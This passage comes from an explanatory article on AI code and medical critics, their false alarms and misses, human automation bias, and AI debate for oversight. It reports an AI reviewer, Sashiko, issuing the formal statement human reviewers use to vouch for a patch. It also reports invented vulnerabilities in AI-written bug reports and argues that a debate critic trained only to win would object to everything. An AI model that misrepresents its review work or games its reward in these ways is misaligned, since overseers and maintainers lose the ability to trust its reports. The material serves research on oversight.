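Between those two messages, Gushchin replied to the complaint about noise that Mason's prompts initially leaned heavily towards avoiding false alarms, "but it comes at the cost of missing real issues". Mason was therefore thinking of relaxing them. Gushchin had no hard data on how much the prompts missed, so this is a developer's impression, but OpenAI faced the same trade-off with its Codex reviewer.

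Gushchin's 20% and Stoakes's 50% may differ partly because they each count different things as false alarms. Stoakes answered Sashiko's findings on another series point by point in *PATCH v3 00/13 mm/huge_memory* (2026). These are the seven he rejected.

| Sashiko's point | Why Stoakes made no change |
|---|---|
| Other functions may share a bug that this patch handles | It is a suggestion for future work, though Sashiko had labelled it a high-priority regression |
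| An error path might crash | The code gets there only after another kernel bug has made the system unstable |
| The code might mishandle one type of memory entry | This is probably impossible, and if not, the problem is older than the series |
| A code comment uses an outdated name | A later patch in the series deletes the comment |
| A function's description is loosely worded | Anyone who wonders can read the function |
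| A warning should test its condition directly | The suggested code would not work, and the point is pedantic |
| The code may free memory that does not exist | Sashiko misread which case the line covers |

Stoakes described only the last two items in the table as hallucinations. Most of the others were true, or at least arguable, but not worth acting on in this series. The table therefore contains two or three false alarms if only false statements count, but seven if comments not worth a busy author's time also count. The Lucent inspections had the same ambiguity over style changes. Sashiko also raised a valid point about the same version of the series, and Stoakes had already credited it with a small fix to an earlier version.

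Comments about older bugs are particularly annoying because they give a patch's author a problem that someone else created. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, measures how common these comments are. He used a script to sort 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches by searching for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch". About 9% of the findings concerned older bugs. They were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. Exelbierd had suspected that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs to different authors, but he found almost no repetition. The script did not check whether the findings were correct.

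### Should authors have to answer an AI critic?

The argument grew sharper when Andrew Morton, who decides which memory-management patches go forward, changed the rules. On 21 March, in *PATCH v2 0/9 mm/huge_memory* (2026), an email thread about Stoakes's series, Morton said he would hold patches back until "all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". He would also wait on any series that Sashiko had failed to apply to its own copy of the kernel. Authors would now have to write refutations of false alarms that they could previously read and ignore.

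Stoakes objected strongly. He had just spent a 13-hour day revising three series, and Sashiko could not apply two of them, although they applied cleanly to Morton's own copy. Morton defended the rule with a count of what happened after he pointed authors to Sashiko's reviews.

| Author's response | Emails |
|---|---|
| The patch needs changes | 22 |
| The patch needs no changes | 2 |
| Unclear | 1 |
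| No change here, but other code needs one | A few |
| No reply yet | 10–15 |

Morton called this "a really high hit rate". In the first three rows, 88% of the reviews led to changes. Stoakes added ten unanswered emails to the total and got 63%. More importantly, he pointed out that a review counts as a success here if even one of its comments was right. He estimated that about 50% of the individual comments were valid.

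Morton and Exelbierd can both be right, because Morton's count is compatible with half of all comments being noise. If each comment has an even chance of being valid, independently of the others, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of containing at least one valid comment, and a review with three has an 88% chance. Exelbierd's sample averaged a little over two findings per review. Morton's count may also be too favorable to Sashiko, since an author who wants Morton to accept a patch has a reason to make a small change and avoid an argument.

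Morton's first rule was not to add bugs, and he considered a 50% hit rate "plenty high enough" to justify people's time. If checking the reports meant merging less code with fewer bugs, he thought that was worthwhile. Another developer, Pedro Falcato, asked why an AI review should be compulsory when a review by the human experts on the code was not. In support, Stoakes reported that over about a year of releases, 229 of 1,358 memory-management changes (17%) had gone in without being written or approved by a maintainer responsible for that area. Mike Rapoport, one of those maintainers, added that if delay was acceptable for the sake of catching bugs, Morton could also wait for human reviewers, who notice code that will be hard to maintain.

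Stoakes's other objections concerned the workload:

- An AI critic can produce objections indefinitely, while the people who check them are already overworked.
- A second run on the same patch can raise new points, so an author may never finish answering.
- A newcomer might revise a patch again and again to satisfy hallucinations, until a maintainer steps in.
- Some findings are so intricate that only an expert can tell whether they matter.

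Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to address everything a language model raises, partly because its output changes from run to run. But he thought it reasonable to require answers to critical and high-severity findings. He also thought most developers would want a critic that found every bug and had a false positive rate of 20%. Stoakes answered that Sashiko was very far from that. He proposed that maintainers use it as an aid, look mainly at its most serious findings, and drop any that took too long to check. But the severity labels need checking too, as the "high-priority regression" in the table shows. David Hildenbrand, another maintainer, wanted Sashiko to report only serious regressions, and only when it was extremely sure.

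Morton's case is weaker if the time spent on false alarms would otherwise have gone to work at least as valuable as finding bugs, which seems likely in this part of the kernel. By Stoakes's count, Hildenbrand had approved 21% of the reviewed changes that Morton had handled since early 2025, and Stoakes himself 16%. Refuting false alarms leaves them less time to review other patches, so Sashiko's false alarms can lead human reviewers to miss bugs. Nobody in the thread measured whether that loss outweighed the gain from the bugs Sashiko caught.

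The complaints continued after Sashiko began sending its reviews by email. In May, Kozlowski (2026) objected in *Stop false review statements* to the number of false positives and misleading comments. He was especially angry that the bot had issued the formal statement that human reviewers use to take responsibility for having checked a patch.

### Does a fruitless question teach anyone?

Exelbierd wanted to know whether Sashiko raised more false alarms than human reviewers. He first defined a false alarm as any substantial comment that led to no change in the code, but soon dropped this definition because such comments can still be useful. When one developer questions another's patch and the patch turns out to be sound, the reviewer has usually learned something about the code, the author may have learned to explain it better, and both can be more confident that it works.

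An AI critic's mistaken question usually brings less benefit than a human reviewer's, because the code's author does all the work of checking and the model doesn't remember the answer. If a maintainer insists on a reply, the author must also defend sound code in public against a machine, which Exelbierd finds most galling. He suggests letting trusted developers dismiss AI findings on instinct, while a long-term record shows them which kinds of real bug they tend to dismiss. But he adds that every such system he knows of is used abusively against the people it profiles.

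Kernel developers made similar points under an article about Sashiko on LWN, a Linux news site. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) wrote that most developers he had talked to found the false alarms acceptable. He said checking them took about as much effort as answering a maintainer, whose own false positives are just called questions. Another commenter, pm215, replied that answering a person passes on knowledge, while a false alarm from a tool is "pure loss". He cited the makers of Coverity, an older program that searches code for bugs, who considered a false positive rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%, because users who see too many false positives stop taking the real warnings seriously.

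In reply, pbonzini argued that a false alarm from a language model can still be useful. One of Sashiko's findings on his patches described a failure that could not happen now but could later, which suggested that the code needed an explanatory comment. Another commenter, khim, thought that most code a model wrongly flags is tricky enough to deserve a comment. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) found that rejecting false alarms was often "a productive learning exercise", though he could see why someone in a hurry would disagree.

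A developer can learn from an AI reviewer's mistake, but the AI usually doesn't learn from the developer's reply. Sometimes a person can pass the lesson on. Gushchin credits Mason with improving the AI reviews of one kernel subsystem by reading developers' replies and adjusting the prompts. This takes more human time, however, and only works if developers explain their objections.

False alarms can do harm beyond the time they take. *False positive identification rate* (iabervon, 2026) points out that a convincing but mistaken comment may lead an author to "fix" working code and break it. Sashiko's 53% includes only the bugs it would have caught, not any it might cause this way. Another user replied that the fear seemed overblown because he had never seen Sashiko insist on a fix and be wrong, but neither user had data.

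### How often do developers adopt AI suggestions?

Large studies can't interview every author, so they often use something close to Exelbierd's first definition and check whether the code changed. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. They looked at the suggestions in these conversations, meaning comments with replacement code the author can accept directly. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change to the same line moved the code closer to it and survived into the merged version.

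Authors adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people and 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI reviewers. The gap was nearly as wide for suggestions about defects (53.7% against 16.7%) as for general improvements (59.2% against 16.8%), so differences in the kinds of problem that people and AI reviewers comment on do not explain it.

The 83% figure is not the share of AI suggestions that were false alarms. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to, and sorted them by the reason given.

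| Why the suggestion went unadopted | Share |
|---|---|
| It was wrong or would have broken the code | 28.7% |
| The author fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already dealt with it | 16.4% |
| The author reported a fix, but the researchers found no matching change | 11.2% |
| The author preferred another style or implementation | 10.2% |
| The author put it off until later | about 8.5% |
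| Unclear | 1.0% |

In the second, fourth and sixth rows (about 44% in total), the author seems to have accepted that there was something to fix. Even the first row includes more than false alarms, because a suggestion can contain bad code and still point to a real bug. If these 383 were typical of all unadopted suggestions, about 53% of the AI reviewers' suggestions, including the adopted ones, would have identified something real. That is close to Stoakes's estimate for Sashiko, but the agreement may be a coincidence. At least 85% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment, and nobody knows why those authors didn't reply. They may have judged the comment wrong or trivial, or never read it.

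The human figure is equally hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues did not sort the reasons developers rejected people's suggestions, so the study has no human false alarm rate to compare with the AI one. Human reviewers offered replacement code in only 21% of their conversations, compared with 57% for AI reviewers, and may have done so mainly when they were sure. Developers can also ignore a bot more easily than a colleague whose approval the patch needs. The study does show that developers acted on a much smaller share of AI suggestions than human ones, at least with the tools of 2025.

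Another measure is whether the pull request gets merged. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied pull requests written by AI coding agents. Among those that received comments but no formal decision, project members merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by automated reviewers and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. The researchers then searched the automated comments on the first group's 98 rejected or abandoned requests for signs of important problems, such as crashes, security holes and poor performance. On 60% of these requests, at most 30% of the comments contained such signs.

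Chowdhury and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that noisy comments substantially contribute to the abandonment of pull requests. They didn't measure the noise in the requests that succeeded, which may have been just as high. Pull requests that no person commented on may also have been unwanted from the start, and a critic that correctly exposes bad code should lower the merge rate. The signal measure also relies on keywords, so it can miss valid comments that don't contain them.

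### Bug reports from strangers

Sashiko's developers can adjust it when people complain. Open-source projects also receive findings from strangers, who paste code into a chatbot and send whatever it reports to the project's security team. The sender spends a few minutes and hopes for a reward. The team can't safely ignore the report, because it might describe a real way for attackers to break in.

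In April 2019, curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, began a bug bounty that paid people for finding security flaws. It paid out more than $100,000 for 87 genuine flaws, according to the blog post *AI didn't kill curl's bug bounty. The bounty did*. But by July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was describing in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) how AI-written reports hurt and exhausted the team. In a later talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg said that the reports contained invented vulnerabilities and made-up function names, or flagged code merely because it used a common function such as strcpy, which copies text. Many were long and elaborate, and someone had to check every claim by hand.

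Stenberg first tried to discourage the senders. LWN reported from one of his talks that he added a form asking whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. Curl ended the bounty in January 2026. Stenberg told a Swedish electronics news site that the team had to "brake the flood in order not to drown". The share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen below 5%, or more than 19 false alarms for every real flaw.

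In the same interview, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl. Banning AI outright would have shut out reports like these. He blamed the senders more than the technology, since the prospect of a reward encouraged people to submit reports without checking them and to label every one critical. Ending the payments removed that incentive without turning away people who had found real problems. Curl also moved its vulnerability reporting off HackerOne's platform.

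The problem extended beyond curl. In March 2026 HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in shared open-source software. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the company attributed the pause to a volume of AI-assisted submissions that had overwhelmed its capacity to sort them. The false alarms led directly to misses, because a paused programme also stops rewarding people for finding real flaws.

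One response is to make senders filter their findings before a project sees them. Agarwal's system for finding security flaws has AI agents challenge each candidate flaw, and requires a practical test before anyone reports it. The system discarded about 79% of roughly 171 candidates, which gives some idea of what maintainers would receive from a bug-hunter who skipped these checks.

The filter made both kinds of mistake. Ten AI reviewers unanimously confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The error was found only when a fresh copy of the model compiled the software and ran a test. In another project, the reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw. It later received an official vulnerability number, but only because the rejected candidate was brought back.

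## How do a critic's errors change what a human reviewer decides?

When a critic only advises, a human reviewer can discard its false alarms and find flaws it missed. The reviewer can also ignore a correct finding, act on a wrong one, or stop looking because the critic found nothing. Researchers have measured these reactions to warning systems for decades, mostly with simple alarms and medical images.

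### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer proposed that users trust a warning system in two separate ways. Compliance is acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance is not taking precautions when it gives none. An engineer who changes code because an AI reviewer reported a bug is complying, and one who skims a change because the AI reviewer reported nothing is relying. The idea came out of an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), in which people made poor use of warnings whether or not the warnings were valid. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed it further.

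False alarms should reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. A reasonable reviewer would comply according to the critic's precision and rely on it according to the share of its acceptances that are right. Both depend on the base rate. When the base rate fell from 20% to 2% in the earlier example, the critic's precision dropped from 69% to 16%, while the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 97.3% to 99.8%. So as the incoming work improves, a sensible reviewer trusts the critic's objections less and its acceptances more, even though the critic hasn't changed.

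People who hear too many false alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue or the "cry wolf" effect. In the opposite failure, automation bias, people accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it.

Even a lenient critic can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it looks for is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. An outside check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 17% of stays without sepsis. Because few patients had sepsis, about 88% of the alerts were false.

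### Does catching more flaws help if people stop listening?

Suppose a batch of work contains 100 flaws. A noisy critic reports 95 of them, but its false alarms have worn the reviewers down and they act on only half of its correct findings, which leads to action on 47.5 flaws. A precise critic reports 70, and reviewers act on 95% of those, or 66.5 flaws. The critic that sees less achieves more. (The numbers are invented.)

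Reviewers usually look at the work themselves as well. If the critic leads to action on a share q of the flaws, and reviewers find a share s of the rest on their own, the total is

q + (1 − q) × s

The precise critic stays ahead as long as s is the same for both critics and below 100%, though its lead shrinks as s rises. But s probably differs between them, because people who trust a critic's silence search less.

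| Flaws acted on, out of 100 | Noisy critic | Precise critic |
|---|---|---|
| Because of the critic alone | 47.5 | 66.5 |
| Reviewers find half of the rest with either critic | 73.8 | 83.3 |
| Reviewers find 60% of the rest with the noisy critic and 20% with the precise one | 79.0 | 73.2 |

The noisy critic does better in the last row because its users search harder. If users of the precise critic stopped searching altogether, the noisy critic would do better once its own users found just over 36% of the rest.

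This reversal assumes that reviewers can find flaws they have already dismissed. Of the 52.5 flaws left over with the noisy critic, 47.5 were reported by the critic and dismissed by the reviewers. A reviewer who has just dismissed a finding is unlikely to discover the same flaw independently. If searching recovers only flaws that the critic never mentioned, the totals in the last row become 50.5 and 72.5, and the precise critic is ahead again. The noisy critic's advantage therefore depends on reviewers searching with an open mind, for example by examining the work before they see the critic's report.

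Experiments on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) support having reviewers search an image before they see the computer's prompts. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), some participants saw the prompts together with the image. Others searched the image first, then saw the prompts and confirmed or changed their answer. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When the prompts were correct, however, they missed 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% for participants who saw the prompts from the start.

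### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this question directly in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in a journal in 2007). They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge's value left the permitted range, which counted as a system failure. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

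A quarter of the students had no help with the gauge. The rest heard a voice whenever an automatic aid detected a failure, and the researchers told them in advance whether the aid was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts on the 40 failures | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Alerts on the 40 sound trials | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
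| Student's d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Students whose aid was prone to misses did about as well as those with no aid.

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid responded to theirs. False alarms damaged both kinds of trust. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice. Yet even while the voice was silent, they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. Their tracking also looked worse than the miss-prone group's, but that difference could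 be due to chance.

The details don't fit the "cry wolf" story very well. Students acted on 93% of the false-alarm-prone aid's correct alerts, far more than the half assumed in the invented example, and on 35% of its false ones. Dixon and colleagues' response rates imply that this group caught about 93% of all failures and wrongly reported failures on about 30% of the sound trials, compared with 96% and 18% for the miss-prone group. The false alarms did harm mainly by slowing students down and leading them to report failures that weren't there, and only slightly by making them ignore real ones.

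These are rough estimates because each group had about eight students. The false-alarm-prone aid also interrupted its users 72 times, compared with 8 for the miss-prone aid, and the interruptions alone may have hurt their tracking. Another possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more readily than misses.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, tried to remove that difference in visibility. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid, they saw either a red cue, meaning the digit was there, or a green cue, meaning it wasn't. After each answer, they learned whether they had been right. For half the students, the red cues were 90% accurate and the green cues were either 75% or 95% accurate. For the other half, the figures were reversed.

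The accuracy of the green cues had no effect on how students treated the red ones. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, students showed no sign of using the green cues, even though 90% of those were right. So false alarms undermined reliance even when misses were just as visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more, so that any kind of error leads them to check for themselves. They also mention a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey with the opposite pattern, in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger loss of precision. The evidence for an asymmetry is decent, but it comes from students doing artificial tasks.

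The same students would have done better by always following the cues. The more accurate cues had a d' of 3.03 on their own. Students who combined them with their own judgement reached 2.05 in their first block with cues and 2.39 in their second, compared with about 1 without cues. A reviewer who overrules a good critic too often can make the final decisions less accurate than the critic's own.

### What happens when the computer misses a cancer?

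Breast screening provides the best evidence on misses. Computer-aided detection tools mark areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers 60 cases, half of them cancers. The researchers chose cancers that an older tool had mostly failed to mark. The readers recalled so few of the women with cancer that the researchers had 19 more readers judge the same cases without computer-aided detection.

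| Cancers | Recalled with prompts | Recalled without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marked the cancer (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Tool marked only other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Tool marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |

Many readers seem to have concluded that a woman was healthy because the tool marked nothing on her film. However, the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with prompts did 9 points worse even on cancers that the tool had marked. That gap could be chance, or these readers could have been somewhat less skilled or less willing to recall anyone. The gap on unmarked cancers was 25 points, so group differences of that size would explain only part of it.

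Readers with prompts also recalled slightly fewer healthy women (10% against 14%), though this difference could be chance too. If we take the averages at face value, their d' was 1.3 against 1.5 for the other group, and their c was 0.6 against 0.3. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from a shift in threshold towards acceptance.

The tool's false alarms may have made readers more likely to trust it when it placed no prompts. In earlier tests, it placed about two prompts on the average case, most of them irrelevant, so readers could learn more from a film with no prompts than from one with several. Alberdi and colleagues think that some readers stopped searching early, and that others saw something suspicious but dismissed it because there was no prompt. The readers had learned to trust the tool on test sets where it missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it missed two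 thirds in this set. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought that it had missed the usual proportion.

An experiment with a modern AI system found a similar drop. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from Britain's national screening programme judge 60 cases without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

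The second result is odd, since a false prompt should make a reader more suspicious. Readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both changes. The study can't rule this out because the unaided round always came first. The AI's scores may also have reassured readers, who perhaps took a low score as a weak sign that a woman was healthy. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images carried prompts with suspicion scores of 35% or less. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her without AI, but only two did with it.

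According to AuntMinnie, the researchers advise manufacturers to prioritize reducing misses, because readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson from the gauge experiment, and the difference between the tasks helps explain why. A screening reader examines every film anyway and can check a marked spot in seconds, while the students had to divide their attention between two tasks. Even so, the researchers warn against adding prompts. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on cases with no prompts and 34 seconds on cases with four or more, although cases with many prompts may also have been harder.

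Readers don't always dismiss false alarms, either. *The message matters* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which wrong prompts raised the false alarm rate and missing prompts raised the miss rate above the unaided level. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a supposed AI's overall rating of each mammogram. When the rating was right, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 45.5% correctly, and inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The "AI" was invented and was wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, but they do suggest that an overall rating is harder to resist than a mark on an image.

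Warning people about the drawbacks of prompts helps somewhat. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a warning made no difference at first, but a stronger one with fuller instructions reduced participants' over-reliance on the prompts.

### What happens in real screening?

These experiments included far more cancers and AI errors than a clinic would see. A critic that occasionally misleads its users can still help them overall, but only a trial in ordinary conditions can show whether it does.

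The largest randomised one is Sweden's MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious areas for them. The table adds detection figures from an earlier report on the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

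| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI, the radiologists caught more cancers without recalling more healthy women, so their discrimination improved (d' rose from about 2.8 to 3.0). Their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers surfacing between screenings, and it did not. The rate was slightly lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

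Some radiologists in MASAI may well have missed cancers because the AI had marked nothing, but found a larger number with its help, so the trial doesn't show that they resisted automation bias. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of sending riskier examinations to two readers. And it did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), so the benefit to patients of the extra detections is unknown.

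Studies in other countries found similar results, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings after AI was introduced, while the false alarm rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalls were slightly lower with AI (37.4 versus 38.3 per 1,000).

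### Does this apply to text and code?

The same arithmetic applies to any advisory critic. A finding helps only if someone acts on it, and how much people trust the critic when it objects, and when it doesn't, should depend on the base rate of flaws. The effect sizes don't carry over to code review, because a reviewer may spend an hour on one change that contains no flaws or ten, and the critic gives reasons that the reviewer can test.

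Studies of written advice show both benefit and harm. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people given AI critiques found 45% of hidden flaws, compared with 27% without them, with almost no loss of precision. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews also removed many of its invented bugs. But Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked on six written cases. Half could consult a language model's ordinary suggestions. The other half got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course gave partial protection. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

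People can also gain much less from good advice than they could, as the students did when they overruled their cues. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92% on difficult written cases, compared with 76% for physicians who could consult it and 74% for those who used only conventional resources.

Sánchez suggests that AI may have helped people more with images than with diagnosis because its output on images is easier to check. A reader can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a fluently argued diagnosis takes about as much work as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits code review, where a reported crash is much easier to check than a vague claim of faulty logic. If the explanation is right, false alarms should do much less harm when they come with a test.

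Misses may be more dangerous in code than in the laboratory. The students in both alarm experiments learned after every trial whether their answer had been right, so they could see when the system had been wrong. A programmer may discover a missed bug months later, or never, and so may keep trusting a lenient critic when it reports no problems. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong Django patches even at high effort, and a reviewer who skimmed patches because it had accepted them would probably pass most of those too. This is an inference from the mammography results, since none of the code studies compared people's reviews with and without seeing an AI reviewer's acceptance.

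### Are people reviewing less?

Data from open-source AI projects are consistent with human reviewers paying less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to June 2026 across 224 organisations, excluding 42 accounts that submitted huge numbers of changes automatically. Human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate in pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% in those without. The share of pull requests without signs of AI that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%, so people were still approving changes but commented less on each line.

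Bodkin and colleagues looked for AI in the writing of the code and did not compare projects with and without AI reviewers, so the decline doesn't show that AI critics made anyone complacent. A simpler explanation is that reviewers have more code to review. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, which would still attract about 1.3 times as many comments at 46% of the old comment rate. This calculation is rough because the two figures describe different groups, but it looks more like reviewers are spreading their effort over more code than giving up. Machine-written changes may also contain more routine code that needs no comment.

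Overstretched reviewers have more reason to assume that work is sound when a critic flags nothing. Feeling personally responsible may counter this. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin's group makes a proposal that no company has yet tried. Outside auditors would regularly ask AI developers to explain their own systems without AI help, and development of a system would stop if nobody could.

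## Does debate filter out a critic's errors?

A person who reads an AI critic's report usually sees only the critic's side, so a false alarm goes unchallenged unless the reader checks it. Debate adds a defender for the work. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Many experiments now use a weaker AI model as the judge, to imitate a future in which people oversee systems more capable than themselves.

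Some debates ask the judge to choose between two given answers, one right and one wrong. A judge who picks the wrong answer rejects sound work and accepts flawed work in the same decision, so every mistake is both a false alarm and a miss, and accuracy is the only thing to measure. In other debates, a proposer produces a single piece of work, a critic examines it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Each mistake is then either a false alarm or a miss, and a debate can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

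### What can a defender put right?

Suppose a strict critic objects to 90% of flawed items and 60% of sound ones. The proposer answers each objection, and the judge drops it if the answer is convincing. If the judge drops 80% of the spurious objections, the false alarm rate falls to 12%. If the judge also drops 10% of the real objections, the hit rate falls to 81%. A more persuasive proposer might convince the judge to drop half the real objections.

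| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Rebuttals clear 80% of spurious and 10% of real objections | 81% | 12% | 2.1 |
| Rebuttals clear 80% of spurious and 50% of real objections | 45% | 12% | 1.0 |

The first kind of rebuttal doubles d', which measures how well the process tells flawed work from sound work. The persuasive proposer's rebuttal leaves d' unchanged and only turns the critic's strict judgments into lenient verdicts. Neither rebuttal helps with the 10% of flawed items that the critic passed, because a defender has no reason to point out flaws the critic overlooked.

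The critic's reward also affects how often it raises false alarms. In the simplest version of the game, the critic wins when the judge rejects the work. If the judge falls for one in ten spurious objections to sound work, a critic that objects to sound work wins a tenth of the time, while one that admits the work is sound never wins. A critic trained only to win should therefore object to everything, which gives it a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. Its verdict is then worthless, and any useful information has to come from what it objects to.

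This need not ruin the process. If rebuttals still cleared 80% of spurious objections and 10% of real ones, the final hit rate would be 90% and the false-alarm rate 20%, again giving a d' of about 2.1. But the same training also teaches the critic to make spurious objections harder to clear and the proposer to clear real ones.

### Debates between two given answers

The early experiments mostly had judges choose between two answers. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 tested debate on questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate could beat consultancy in these experiments because the debaters brought out evidence from the hidden passage, and that the advantage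 weakened when the judge could read the passage too. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind extended the work to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weak models judging strong ones, and found smaller gains.

A single adviser, or consultant, is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because AI judges tend to agree with whatever the consultant argues. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, it must also have accepted 44% of the wrong ones.

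Newer studies with human judges favour debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words.

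| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People's gain is statistically significant, but they began below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance. Across more than forty experiments with AI judges, results ranged from significant gains to losses. These figures don't show whether debate makes a judge stricter or more lenient, because the judges had to choose one of two statements and could not reject both.

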